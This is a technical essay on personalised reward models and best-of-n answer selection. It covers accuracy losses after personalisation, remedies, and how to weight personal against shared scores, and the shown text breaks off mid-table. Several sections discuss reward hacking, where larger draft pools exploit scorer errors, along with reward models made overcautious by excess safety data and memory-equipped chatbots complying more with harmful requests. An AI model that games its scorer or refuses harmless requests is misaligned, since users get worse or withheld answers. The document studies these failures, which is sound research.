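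Accuracy varies widely between users, which the averages don't show. For the Personal-LLM user who agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, the shared reward model predicted 35% of choices correctly. A separate model raised this to 71%, GPO to 81%, and user embeddings only to 57%. But GPO fell below 50% for two other users, for whom the shared model had scored 82% and 58%. VPL's results matched the shared model's to the last digit for all eight users, so either VPL had stopped using the profile or the published table contains a copying error.

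### The RewardBench test

To measure the personalisation tax, Dong and colleagues used RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with a known better answer, which covers chat, difficult chat questions, safety and reasoning. They took an existing reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on the preference data, and tested it again. They report declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. The full results, in per cent, are more complicated:

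| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before fine-tuning | 92 | 84 | 96 | 60 |
| TL;DR | Separate | 93 | 84 | 97 | 62 |
| TL;DR | Shared | 87 | 83 | 95 | 58 |
| Personal-LLM | Separate | 88 | 83 | 94 | 55 |
| Personal-LLM | Shared | 83 | 75 | 91 | 47 |
| P-SOUPS | Separate | 82 | 77 | 76 | 58 |
| P-SOUPS | Shared | 70 | 58 | 65 | 49 |

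On TL;DR, separate models lost no points. On Personal-LLM they lost 4 points in safety and 1 in reasoning, and on P-SOUPS they lost 10 in safety and 7 in reasoning. Their largest drop, 20 points, was in ordinary chat.

The shared reward model, which has no information about individual users, lost more in every category on every dataset. On P-SOUPS it fell by 22 points in safety and 26 in reasoning. Adding a user ID to the prompt barely changed this, with safety at 70% and reasoning at 54%. So most of what Dong and colleagues call a personalisation tax seems to come from fine-tuning on this data, and fitting one user at a time reduced the loss.

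A likely reason is that users in the pooled data contradict each other. When users split evenly on a pair, the model fits the data best by giving both responses the same score. Training on thousands of such pairs pushes the model to ignore differences between responses, perhaps including differences it needs to recognise unsafe answers. One simulated user's choices are consistent, so training on them doesn't have this effect. Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

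Personalisation was still not harmless. A developer who already has the original model would not replace it with one trained on P-SOUPS, so they would compare the separate models with the original. In that comparison, safety accuracy falls from 92% to 82%, so the error rate more than doubles, from 8% to 18%.

A loss of 10 points may not be typical, because the RewardBench results cover only separate models, the shared model and the model with a user ID. They leave out VPL, GPO and user embeddings, which are closer to what a product with many users would need. The results for separate models are also averages, so they don't show whether one user's model lost far more than the others.

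Both datasets with losses are synthetic, and some of the losses may reflect accurate learning. If a simulated user wants less informative answers, a reward model that has learned this will fail test pairs where the better answer is more informative. In Personal-LLM the users are reward models, so a faithful copy of one that judges safety badly will also judge it badly. Real people can have unusual priorities too. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an example of stated priorities, in the format that PRISM collects, with factuality at 98 and safety at 29. The only dataset of human choices showed no loss for separate models, but its annotators also disagreed least, so it is unclear whether real users or low disagreement explains the result.

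The reward model was also weak by later standards. It scored 60% on hard chat, while two versions of Skywork-Reward, a widely used open reward model, scored 87% and 91% in results collected in *ReasonGRM* (2025). A better model may lose more accuracy because it starts higher, or less because it is harder to damage. Nobody examined the responses the model would select in best-of-n, either. Drafts from a single language model often differ less than the two responses in a benchmark pair, so a 10-point fall on RewardBench could correspond to a larger or smaller loss of quality in best-of-n.

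### Evidence from newer reward models

Research since then has mostly focused on personal accuracy. The main experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Cai, Li and colleagues (*One Adapts to Any*, 2026) measured how well the model predicts users' choices or wishes, but did not test its judgement of general quality before and after personalisation. So there is still no good estimate of how much personalisation weakens this ability in the newest designs.

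The closest substitute is *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests general and personalised reward models on the same pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model with no user information ranked 68.5% of pairs correctly, averaged over three topics. Of the personalised models, which were fine-tuned from a language model of the same size, GPO and VPL scored about 64%, SynthesizeMe 60% and PAL 50%. General judgement helps on this test because annotators also found the rejected responses slightly less relevant and helpful. The personalised models may therefore have lost some general judgement, or never learned it as well, since Skywork-Reward was trained differently. They were also at a disadvantage because they had only one question per user to work with. The fine-tuned model without any user information scored only 59%, below GPO and VPL, so leaving out the user did not protect the model,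 as in Dong and colleagues' results.

A profile can also affect judgement without fine-tuning. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested chatbots that remember their users. In most categories of harm, chatbots with harmless memories complied with harmful requests more often than the same chatbots without memory. The effect was largest when the chatbot retrieved detailed memories and smallest when it stored abstract ones. The paper tested chatbots rather than reward models, but a generative reward model that reads past choices in its prompt is similar enough to warrant the same test, even if its weights are frozen.

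*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues the opposite, that capability and personalisation are "not competing objectives". It argues first that an answer pitched at the wrong level of expertise fails the user whatever the model's benchmark scores. That is true, and a general test set would miss this kind of failure. Its other argument is that personalisation with few extra parameters adds little overhead to a capable model. But low overhead doesn't show that the model keeps its general judgement, which was partly lost on P-SOUPS.

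### Remedies

The obvious remedy for personal pairs that contain no errors is to add pairs that do. During training, the developer can mix each user's comparisons with general ones, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and minimise

(loss on personal pairs) + λ × (loss on general pairs)

where λ sets how much the general pairs count. This differs from the mixed loss in Li and colleagues' method, which uses the same personal comparisons twice and so adds no new information about errors. For the general pairs to protect Mara's scores directly, the model has to score them with her profile attached. If they always come with an empty profile, the model can learn to judge safety well for anonymous users only.

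In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with general pairs, but added them before personalisation rather than during it. They first trained LLaMA-7B as a general reward model, then customised it to one of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art. ChatGPT answered each of 13,000 questions in the style of each domain, and the customised training taught the model to prefer one domain's answer over the others. The general training used either about 91,000 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, or these plus two further datasets.

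With the larger general set, the model kept more of its accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness while it learned the domain. Average accuracy on the domain pairs fell from 83.1% to 82.2%, but it was only 77.9% without any general training, so this training also helped the model learn the customised preferences.

Cheng and colleagues got a better trade-off by training the model in the customised stage to predict the preferred response word by word, as well as to rank pairs. When the prediction task had a weight of 0.1, the model kept clearly more of its general accuracy, and domain accuracy hardly changed, at 82.9%. With a weight of 1, domain accuracy fell. The results are encouraging, but each domain had around 49,000 training pairs, far more than Mara will ever provide. A domain style written by ChatGPT is also easier to learn than a person's taste.

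Adding too many safety pairs could also make the reward model overcautious. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that language models trained with too many safety examples refused even harmless requests. A reward model with the same fault would pick the draft that only tells Mara to see a doctor.

Freezing shared parameters prevents forgetting in those parameters, and fitting fewer parameters per user reduces the risk of overfitting. Cai and colleagues take fixed vectors from Skywork-Reward, learn two base scoring functions from many users, and fit only two weights for each new user. The starting weights are learned so that one small update works well. On PRISM, Skywork-Reward alone ranked 59.5% of pairs correctly, a shared model trained on its vectors ranked 64.4% correctly, and the personalised model ranked 64.9% correctly. When they fitted each user's weights without the learned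 starting weights, accuracy was 63.1%, lower than the shared model's.

If a user's two weights are non-negative and not both zero, their weighted sum scores a correct answer above a wrong one whenever both base functions do. Adding base functions makes the model more flexible, but they will all agree less often, so this guarantee covers fewer cases. The published formula also allows negative weights, which can reverse the order. Freezing therefore keeps the information needed to recognise errors, but it doesn't ensure that every user's score uses it.

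The third remedy is to leave a general reward model unchanged and use it as a second scorer when choosing among the drafts. Personal training can't damage this model, but each draft then needs two scores. Dong and colleagues' results suggest keeping the model from before training on personal data, which had 92% safety accuracy, rather than the shared model trained on everyone's P-SOUPS choices, which had 70%.

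### Running the check

Developers can check whether a personalised reward model still judges general quality by comparing it with the general reward model that the product would otherwise use. Both should be run on the same general test set, with the personalised model conditioned on each of several users in turn. If personalisation involved training, a shared model trained on the same data is also worth testing. Without that comparison, the losses Dong and colleagues found would have looked like the effect of fitting individuals.

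RewardBench on its own is no longer a demanding test. In the results that *ReasonGRM* collects, Skywork-Reward built on Gemma 2 27B scores 93.8% on RewardBench but 67.3% on a harder benchmark with subtler differences between responses. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores 92.2% and 69.5%. Subtle differences matter in best-of-n because all the drafts come from the same language model. It would be useful to add a few hundred pairs of drafts from the product, with a known error in one draft of each pair. In some pairs, the draft with the error should be the one that better fits the user's preferences, such as a short wrong answer paired with a long right one for Mara.

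The test should include some users with very few past choices and some with unusual choices, since averages can hide a failure. If nine users lose 1 point of safety accuracy and the tenth loses 21, the mean loss is only 3 points. The report should give the mean result and the worst user's result separately for safety, correctness and relevance, and count how many pairs changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A net loss of 20 correct pairs could mean 20 changed from right to wrong, or 100 did and 80 changed the other way.

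Measuring accuracy for the worst-served users requires enough test pairs per user. Cai and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 65% on PRISM users' own choices, but 38% for the worst tenth of users. Even if the model were exactly 65% accurate for every user, chance alone would bring the worst tenth down to about 37% with ten test pairs each. A general test set avoids most of this problem because every user's model can judge the same 1,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point when accuracy is near 90%. The lowest-scoring models will still look somewhat worse than they are, so it helps to identify them on one half of the pairs and measure their loss of accuracy on the other half.

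A reward model that ignores the profile passes this check perfectly, so the results also need a measure of personalisation. Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's past comparisons, so that they described someone with the opposite taste, and counted how many initially correct predictions changed. For reward models that read past choices in the prompt, 14% of these predictions changed, compared with 78% for their own method, which uses the comparisons to adjust some of the model's weights. If Mara's general scores hold steady but reversing her choices changes almost nothing, the reward model has kept its general quality by not personalising.

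## Sampling the candidates and picking one for the user

The checks so far test the reward model on prepared pairs. In use, it scores drafts that the language model has just written, and the result depends on the drafts as much as on the scores. Selecting an answer for Tom takes five steps:

1. Write the prompt. It contains Tom's question and the product's standing instructions. The developer can also add his profile.
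2. Draw n drafts at a stated temperature, the setting that controls how often the language model departs from its likeliest next word. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the drafts are practically identical, so there is nothing to select. High temperatures give more variety and more mistakes.
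3. Score every draft with Tom's profile. It is worth computing a shared reward model's score at the same time, even if only for the records.
4. Return one draft, normally the one with the highest personal score. The developer can instead give lower-scoring drafts a small chance, or bring in general quality through weights or a minimum standard.
5. Log the whole pool, with all scores, n, the temperature and the version of the profile. The log shows what shared selection would have returned from the same drafts, and what Mara's profile would have picked, without generating anything new. The first 4 or 16 of 64 logged drafts also show what a smaller n would have done. But the log contains personal data, so it needs the same protection as the profile.

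### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between the average and best candidates in the pool. Suppose Tom rated every candidate out of ten, and his ratings within a pool were roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best of 4 candidates would then be about 1.03s above the average, the best of 16 about 1.77s, and the best of 64 about 2.34s. With s = 1, the best of 16 is a clear improvement. With s = 0.1, the candidates are so alike that Tom would hardly notice which one he got, and no reward model could personalise the answer by choosing among them.

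A real scorer captures only part of this headroom. If its scores and Tom's ratings correlate at ρ within the pool, and both are normally distributed, the expected gain is ρ times the headroom. With s = 1 and ρ = 0.3, that is 0.53 points for 16 drafts and 0.70 for 64. Raising ρ to 0.6 gives 1.06 points with 16 drafts, so a better scorer can add more than a much larger pool.

A shared reward model can also capture some of the headroom. If a few drafts are clearer than the rest, Mara and Tom will both prefer them. Personalisation only helps if the two would rank the drafts differently, and sixteen five-line plans may be too similar for that. Raising the temperature may not help, because it mostly varies the wording. Asking for some short drafts and some explanatory ones is more likely to work.

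### Drawing the pool with or without the profile

With the profile in the prompt, more of the drafts should suit the user. Suppose one draft in 16 explains the knee when the prompt doesn't mention Tom's wishes. A pool of 16 then contains at least one explanation 64% of the time. If the profile raises the share to one in two, practically every pool contains several, and the reward model can choose the best of them. (The profile in the prompt can also replace personal selection altogether, which makes it a rival as well as a complement.)

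The disadvantage is that the profile can make the drafts worse before any selection takes place. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people, who judged answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. For each question, the same language model wrote one answer with access to nine retrieved facts about the person and one without. The instructions for using these facts varied:

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
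|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People did not prefer personalised answers overall, and the more strongly the prompt encouraged personalisation, the less they liked the result. The language model mattered even more than the instruction. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answer with memories 48% to 37% when Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers, but preferred the answer without them 60% to 31% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The study selected questions where the memories changed the answer a lot, so the effect on ordinary questions is probably smaller. People's choices were also noisy. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

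One cause is that language models use personal information when they shouldn't. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), models had to judge whether a stored preference was relevant to a request. When the right response was to ignore a single, explicitly stated preference, humans did so 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38%, even though the prompt told them to consider whether it applied. For example, one model suggested party-style gifts for a cat because the user liked lively reunions.

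Personal information can also make answers false. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, describe cases where a model answers a factual question correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. To test the effect on learners, they had small language models act as students and ask larger models for help with questions the small models couldn't answer. Students whose teacher had a user's history in its prompt had 10.5% lower accuracy on average. Because the students were simulated and the teachers were fairly small models from 2024, the size of the effect may not carry over to current products.

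Whether selection can fix such errors depends on how they are distributed across questions. Suppose 20% of drafts contain one. If each draft has an independent 20% chance of an error, a pool of 16 almost always contains plenty of correct answers. But if the profile causes an error in every draft for one question in five and in none for the rest, selection can't help with the affected questions. Errors from a profile are probably closer to the second case, because the prompt for every draft contains the same misleading text.

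A sensible compromise is to draw half the pool with the profile and half without. The scorer then has to recognise when an unpersonalised draft is better, which existing scorers do poorly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that general reward models and a language model acting as judge chose the answers with memories much more often than users did. On 291 pairs where users had a strong preference, these models predicted it only about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on users' choices between such answers reached 72.8% on people outside its training data.

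If personal and shared selection both use drafts written with the profile, any harm from the profile affects both equally, so comparing them won't reveal it. The baselines therefore need separate drafts written without the profile.

### Up to 64 drafts on nine datasets

Ma and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of personal selection from large pools. They measured word overlap with the user's reference text using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing other words in between. ROUGE-L divides the length of this sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, giving a score from 0 to 1.

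Suppose a user's own text is "you should not run on a swollen knee" and a draft reads "you should run on a swollen knee". The longest common sequence has seven words, which is all of the draft and seven-eighths of the user's text, so ROUGE-L is 0.93. The sound advice "rest until the swelling has gone" scores 0. ROUGE-L can reasonably measure whether a text resembles what the user would have written, but not general helpfulness.

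The nine datasets cover three kinds of task:

- short texts in the user's style (news headlines, titles of research papers and tweets)
- long answers to personal questions (on art, lifestyle and society)
- explanations of why a product or place suits the user (from Amazon, Yelp and Google)

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024, generated all the drafts at temperature 1 with the profile in the prompt. Ma and colleagues then trained a ranker with 2.8 million parameters for each dataset. The ranker takes one vector each for the question, the profile and the draft, all computed by the language model, and predicts the draft's ROUGE-L score relative to the rest of the pool. Ma and colleagues compared the ranker with the four general reward models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

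At n = 64, the ranker beat the best of the four on every dataset. Its lead ranged from 0.010 on tweets, where it scored 0.412, to 0.048 on Amazon, where it scored 0.265. On news headlines, paper titles, tweets and the society questions, its results levelled off at around 16 to 32 drafts, so further drafts took more computation for almost no gain.

Some general reward models did worse with more drafts. As n rose from 1 to 64, InternLM2-Reward's ROUGE-L score fell by 0.038 on paper titles and 0.025 on tweets. On the long answers, all four models scored no higher with 64 drafts than with one. They did better on the recommendation tasks, where the largest gain was 0.025. The lower ROUGE-L scores don't mean that the answers became less helpful, because these models may have chosen fuller or clearer answers that used fewer of the words in the reference text.

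The comparison also favours the ranker, because Ma and colleagues trained it on the measure they used to judge it. So they repeated the evaluation with BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, and the ranker still came first on all nine datasets. This is a meaningful check, since the same draft scored highest on both ROUGE-L and BLEU in only 12% to 37% of pools. But BLEU also measures word overlap, so it can't show whether the answers were correct. For the three sets of long answers, the reference texts are model-written answers from *Personalized RewardBench*, so a high score there doesn't mean that a draft resembles the user's own writing.

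Ma and colleagues report their most important result for personalisation in an appendix. In a profile swap on the three recommendation datasets, they gave each trained selector another user's data. This changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008 for their own ranker and for VPL, GPO and the other personalised reward models they tested. User data therefore can't explain much of the ranker's 0.048 lead on Amazon. The ranker had probably learned what reference texts in that dataset generally look like, which a ranker without user data could also have learned.

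Ma and colleagues explain that the profile in the prompt had already personalised the drafts, leaving the selector to judge which was closest to a good reference. That seems plausible, but it means the study is evidence for training a selector on the language model's own drafts, not for conditioning the selector on the user. When they fine-tuned one of the general reward models on the same pools, it captured 22% to 70% of the headroom, far more than before, while a larger version of the ranker captured 12% to 66%. A swap on drafts written without the profile would better test what user information adds.

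The tweets also show that variety can make drafts worse. Ma and colleagues' token-level steering, which takes the most likely word wherever it doesn't intervene, scored 0.426, better than the ranker's pick from 64 drafts at temperature 1. Changing the steering strength tenfold moved the score by less than 0.003, so most of the advantage probably came from taking the most likely word. A single-sample baseline should therefore use the product's normal temperature, or selection may look better than it is.

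### Why more drafts can make the answer worse

A larger pool of drafts contains better ones, but also more that the reward model overrates. Suppose one draft in 100 has a feature that the reward model wrongly ranks above everything else. The system shows the user such a draft 1% of the time with a single sample, 15% with 16 drafts and 47% with 64. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The result is over-optimisation, in which the selected draft's score keeps rising with n while its real quality falls.

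*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, and found errors that are easy to exploit. ArmoRM, one of the four general models in Ma and colleagues' study, preferred the version with bold text in 98% of pairs. Such preferences are easy to introduce by accident. When pairs favouring lists made up 0.7% of the training data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. If Mara has made thirty comparisons, each is over 3% of her data, so a personal reward model could pick up this kind of error from a few coincidences.

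Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the damage on questions with known answers. They sampled up to 512 drafts from a small Llama model for each school maths problem. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Their main reward model was an older, general one, and few products would sample 512 drafts, so drops this large are possible but may not be typical.

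The theory agrees that this can happen with any imperfect scorer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the expected loss, compared with the best possible policy, is at least

c × min(1, √(n × ε²))

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and c is a constant. In this case, four times as many drafts double the minimum loss until it reaches its cap. A scorer with a larger error reaches the cap with fewer drafts. That matters for personalisation because a reward model with little data on a user probably has larger errors, so a user who has answered five questions should get a smaller pool than one who has answered fifty.

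Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that real quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose a draft is good only if its score falls between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%. The chance of returning a good draft is then 31% for one draft, 42% for three, 18% for 16 and 47% for 64, so quality has two turning points. The claim holds if quality, plotted against score, has a single peak. It is safer to have a judge evaluate the results at several values of n than to stop at the first decline.

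### How far selection can move the answers

The usual measure of how much selection changes a language model's output is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them. To calculate it for best-of-n, rank all possible responses by score and let v be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection makes a response at position v about n × v^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average of log v over the selected responses is −1/n, so the divergence is

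log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats. For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. It corresponds to selected responses being typically about six times as likely as before (e^1.84 ≈ 6.3). The figure is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64, so the divergence grows slowly.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is very close to the true divergence when the language model rarely writes the same response twice, as with long answers, but it can be far too high for short ones. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes.

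The bound also holds for personal selection, because once the profile is fixed, the personal score is a scoring function like any other. Best-of-n cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, best-of-16 therefore returns a dangerous draft at most 1.6% of the time, whatever the reward model has learned. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, for the same divergence, the best possible method would beat a single sample less than one percentage point more often than best-of-n does, as judged by the reward model itself.

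But a low divergence doesn't guarantee a good answer. A system that always returned the worst of 16 drafts would have the same bound of 1.84 nats. The bound also applies to the distance from the model that wrote the drafts, so if Tom's profile was in the prompt, the bound doesn't cover any change the profile had already caused.

### Softer selection and penalties

One remedy for over-optimisation is to rely less on small differences in score. Soft best-of-n draws the returned response at random from the pool, choosing response i with probability

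exp(λ × r_i) / (sum of exp(λ × r_j) over the pool)

where r_i is its score. A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives a random pick. Suppose three drafts score 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0. With λ = 5, the top two have chances of 62% and 38%, and the third has practically none. With λ = 1, the chances are 49%, 44% and 7%, so the poor draft sometimes gets through. In personal selection, the same λ can be strict for Mara and lax for Tom unless the system first rescales their scores, as Poddar and colleagues do.

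*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection in robot control, where one model proposes actions and another scores them. Moderately soft selection from 75 candidates did better than always taking the top-scoring candidate, and about 8 to 9 points better than no selection. Very soft selection lost most of this gain, and no setting was best for every measure and type of error. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for choosing λ or n, but it needs examples with both the reward model's score and the real quality, which for personal fit means asking users to rate drafts.

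Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical drafts. It predicts poorly on drafts unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as a measure of how far to distrust the score. The system selects the draft with the highest value of

score − λ × prediction error

With this penalty, accuracy on the school maths problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 drafts. On the harder reasoning tasks it fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, which is much better than 1.7%. However, the penalty alone gave 22.1% on those tasks, so adding the reward model lowered accuracy.

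For personal selection, such a penalty has a drawback that these experiments couldn't reveal. If Tom likes a style that the language model rarely uses, the draft that suits him best is also unusual, so the penalty lowers its score. Users with uncommon tastes could therefore get more typical answers. Testing the penalty separately on those users would show how much personal fit they lose.

Other methods limit how far the selected answers can move from the language model's normal output. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary best-of-n achieves the best possible guarantee on win rate if n is well chosen, but still exploits the scorer if n is too large. The paper's regularised version keeps the guarantee and doesn't get worse as n grows. Yu and colleagues object that an earlier method of this kind was too conservative in practice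 and rejected some answers that really were better.

### Cost, latency and how many drafts to draw

Writing 16 drafts takes about 16 times as much computation as writing one, though the system only has to process the prompt once. On a single graphics card, Ma and colleagues needed 0.65 seconds to write 64 short drafts and about 11 seconds for 64 long ones. Scoring a pool with a general reward model took another 2.4 seconds on average. Their ranker took less than a thousandth of a second, provided it could reuse vectors from the writing stage. Their own code computed the vectors again, which took 0.13 seconds. Different software accounts for part of the gap, but scoring can be fast enough that writing the drafts takes most of the time.

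Latency rises with n even when the drafts are generated in parallel, and Jacobson and colleagues give three reasons why. The user has to wait for the longest draft, which tends to be longer in a larger pool. If the server is full, some drafts must queue. Each additional draft also slightly slows the others that the server is generating.

A fixed n also wastes effort on easy requests. Jacobson and colleagues propose drawing a first batch and then deciding whether a second one is worthwhile. They measure a draft by its percentile among all the drafts the model might write for that prompt. If the best draft so far is at percentile p, from 0 to 1, then m more drafts raise the best percentile by an expected

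(1 − p) − (1 − p^(m+1)) / (m + 1)

The expected gain from eight more drafts is 0.29 if p = 0.6 but 0.009 if p = 0.95. The system draws this second batch if the gain exceeds a penalty based on the number of drafts and the expected wait. If the penalty is equivalent to a gain of 0.1, the system draws the batch when p = 0.6 and stops when p = 0.95. It predicts the wait from the time the first batch took, so it stops sooner on a slow server.

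The true percentile is unknown, so the method estimates it from the scores in the first batch, using a model fitted on other prompts. In simulations, the method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with less compute and waiting time combined, and accounting for latency helped most when waiting times varied a lot. Jacobson and colleagues have not tested it on a live server.

Among other adaptive methods, BEACON and LAND keep drawing drafts until another no longer seems worth generating. AdaBoN divides a fixed budget among many prompts, which suits offline work better than answering a single waiting user. Speculative Rejection stops generating drafts that look poor partway through. That could be risky for personal selection, because it may discard Tom's explanation based on the opening, before the draft reaches the part he wants.

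For personal selection, the system would need to fit its percentile estimates to personal scores, since drafts with very different shared scores may have similar scores under Mara's reward model. The rule also treats a higher-scoring answer as a better one. If Mara's reward model overrates drafts that omit the doctor's warning, and every draft in the first batch includes it, the rule may trigger a second batch that contains a draft without it.

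## Combining the personal score with a shared standard of helpfulness

Adding a score from a shared reward model can stop personal selection from returning drafts like the short plan that omits the doctor's warning. How much this score needs to correct depends on how much personal selection alone reduces general helpfulness.

### What personal selection gives up

Let p be a draft's personal score and g its shared score. Suppose that both are standardised within the pool, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A draft with personal score p then has an expected shared score of ρ × p. The highest personal score in the pool is m on average, where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (1.77 for n = 16). Compared with a random draft, selecting by p alone therefore changes the shared score by an average of

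ρ × m

With 16 drafts, this is a gain of 0.88 standard deviations at ρ = 0.5, no change at ρ = 0, and a loss of 0.53 standard deviations at ρ = −0.3.

Selecting by the shared score g gains the full m, while selecting by the personal score gains ρ × m. Personal selection therefore meets the single-sample reading of "without sacrifice" whenever ρ is at least zero, but it meets the shared-selection reading only at ρ = 1, when both scores rank the drafts identically. A larger pool doesn't change the share of the gain that personal selection keeps, but it increases m, so the shortfall, (1 − ρ) × m, grows for any ρ below 1.

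This calculation treats the shared score as if it were general helpfulness, which it only estimates. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate at 0.6 with the shared score g and 0.4 with the personal score p. Selecting by the personal score then keeps two-thirds of the gain in the judge's ratings that selecting by the shared score would give, whatever ρ is. If ρ is 0.3, the average of the two scores correlates at 0.62 with the ratings, slightly better than the shared score alone. Combining two imperfect scorers can therefore improve general helpfulness even when it is measured by the judge's ratings, provided the scorers' errors differ. A personal reward model fine-tuned from the shared one probably has many of the same errors and would add less.

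### Weighting the two scores

The simplest combination selects the draft with the highest value of w × p + (1 − w) × g, where w is between 0 and 1. The average gain in g is

m × (wρ + 1 − w) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ)

The numerator is the covariance of the shared score with the weighted score, and the square root is the weighted score's standard deviation. Exchanging w and 1 − w gives the gain in p. For 16 drafts, the gains in standard deviations are as follows, with the shared score before the slash and the personal score after it:

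| Weight on p | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared selection) | 1.77 / 0.88 | 1.77 / 0 | 1.77 / −0.53 |
| 0.25 | 1.71 / 1.22 | 1.68 / 0.56 | 1.67 / 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 / 1.53 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.04 / 1.04 |
| 1 (personal selection) | 0.88 / 1.77 | 0 / 1.77 | −0.53 / 1.77 |

At ρ = 0.5 and equal weights, each score gains 1.53, or 87% of its maximum gain. Raising w from 0 to 0.25 reduces the gain in the shared score g by only 3% at ρ = 0.5 and 6% at ρ = −0.3, because that gain peaks at w = 0 and a curve is nearly flat around its peak.

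As with headroom, Tom's own ratings rise only in proportion to their correlation with p, assuming that g adds no further information about them. If that correlation is 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, his ratings rise by 0.46 standard deviations with equal weights and by 0.53 with pure personal selection. Moving from equal weights to pure personal selection therefore raises his ratings by only 0.07 standard deviations, while it lowers the shared score by 0.65. An inaccurate personal scorer should therefore get a small weight.

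A developer can try many weights on logged pools and then have a judge evaluate the drafts selected by a few of those weights. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a similar procedure for Pinterest's home feed. One setting, which staff can change without retraining, shifts priority between two kinds of user activity. The system's estimates at many values of this setting form a curve of possible trade-offs, and staff choose a point on it.

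The best weight probably differs between users. In Shenfeld and colleagues' human evaluation, some participants preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The indifferent participants would gain almost nothing from a response that gave up helpfulness for personal fit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers weights for several standardised rewards from each persona's feedback, but uses them to merge models rather than to choose responses. Inferring the weight on general helpfulness this way would be risky, because it could end up near zero for Mara, like her weight on the doctor's warning. A minimum weight for every user avoids this.

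### Where the normal model fails

The formulas assume that the two scores are related in the same way across the whole pool. Suppose instead that 4 of 16 drafts are garbled and score 4 points lower on both scales, while the scores of the other 12 are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation across the pool is 0.75, so the formula predicts that personal selection keeps 75% of the gain in the shared score. It actually keeps only 38%. Personal selection raises the shared score by 1 point on average, by avoiding the garbled drafts, while shared selection adds another 1.63 points by choosing the best of the 12. Because a few bad drafts can raise the correlation this much, measuring it again without them gives a better idea of how similarly the two scores rank the good drafts.

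Pooling scores from different prompts can also make the correlation look too high. Both scores will be lower on harder prompts, even if they rank the drafts for each prompt differently. Ma and colleagues found this pattern with ROUGE-L and BLEU, two measures of word overlap, which correlated more strongly across prompts than within pools on eight of nine datasets. For the Google recommendations, the correlation was 0.69 across prompts and 0.38 within pools. These figures don't apply to personal and shared scores, but there too, only the correlation within a pool matters for selection.

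An average correlation can hide prompts where personal selection does harm. Nearly all users who ask who South Africa's president is want the same answer, so ρ should be high for that prompt. But ρ may be negative when Mara, who dislikes caveats, asks about painkillers. The relationship can also weaken at the top of a large pool, where the highest personal scores increasingly reflect the scorer's errors. An average in standard deviations also poorly describes risks like a missing warning, which may hardly change a draft's score but make the draft dangerous.

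### Four drafts for Tom

Suppose Tom's question about his knee produces four drafts, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Draft | Shared score | Personal score |
|---|---|---|
| A: careful plan, almost no explanation | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: sound explanation and a short plan | 0.7 | 0.7 |
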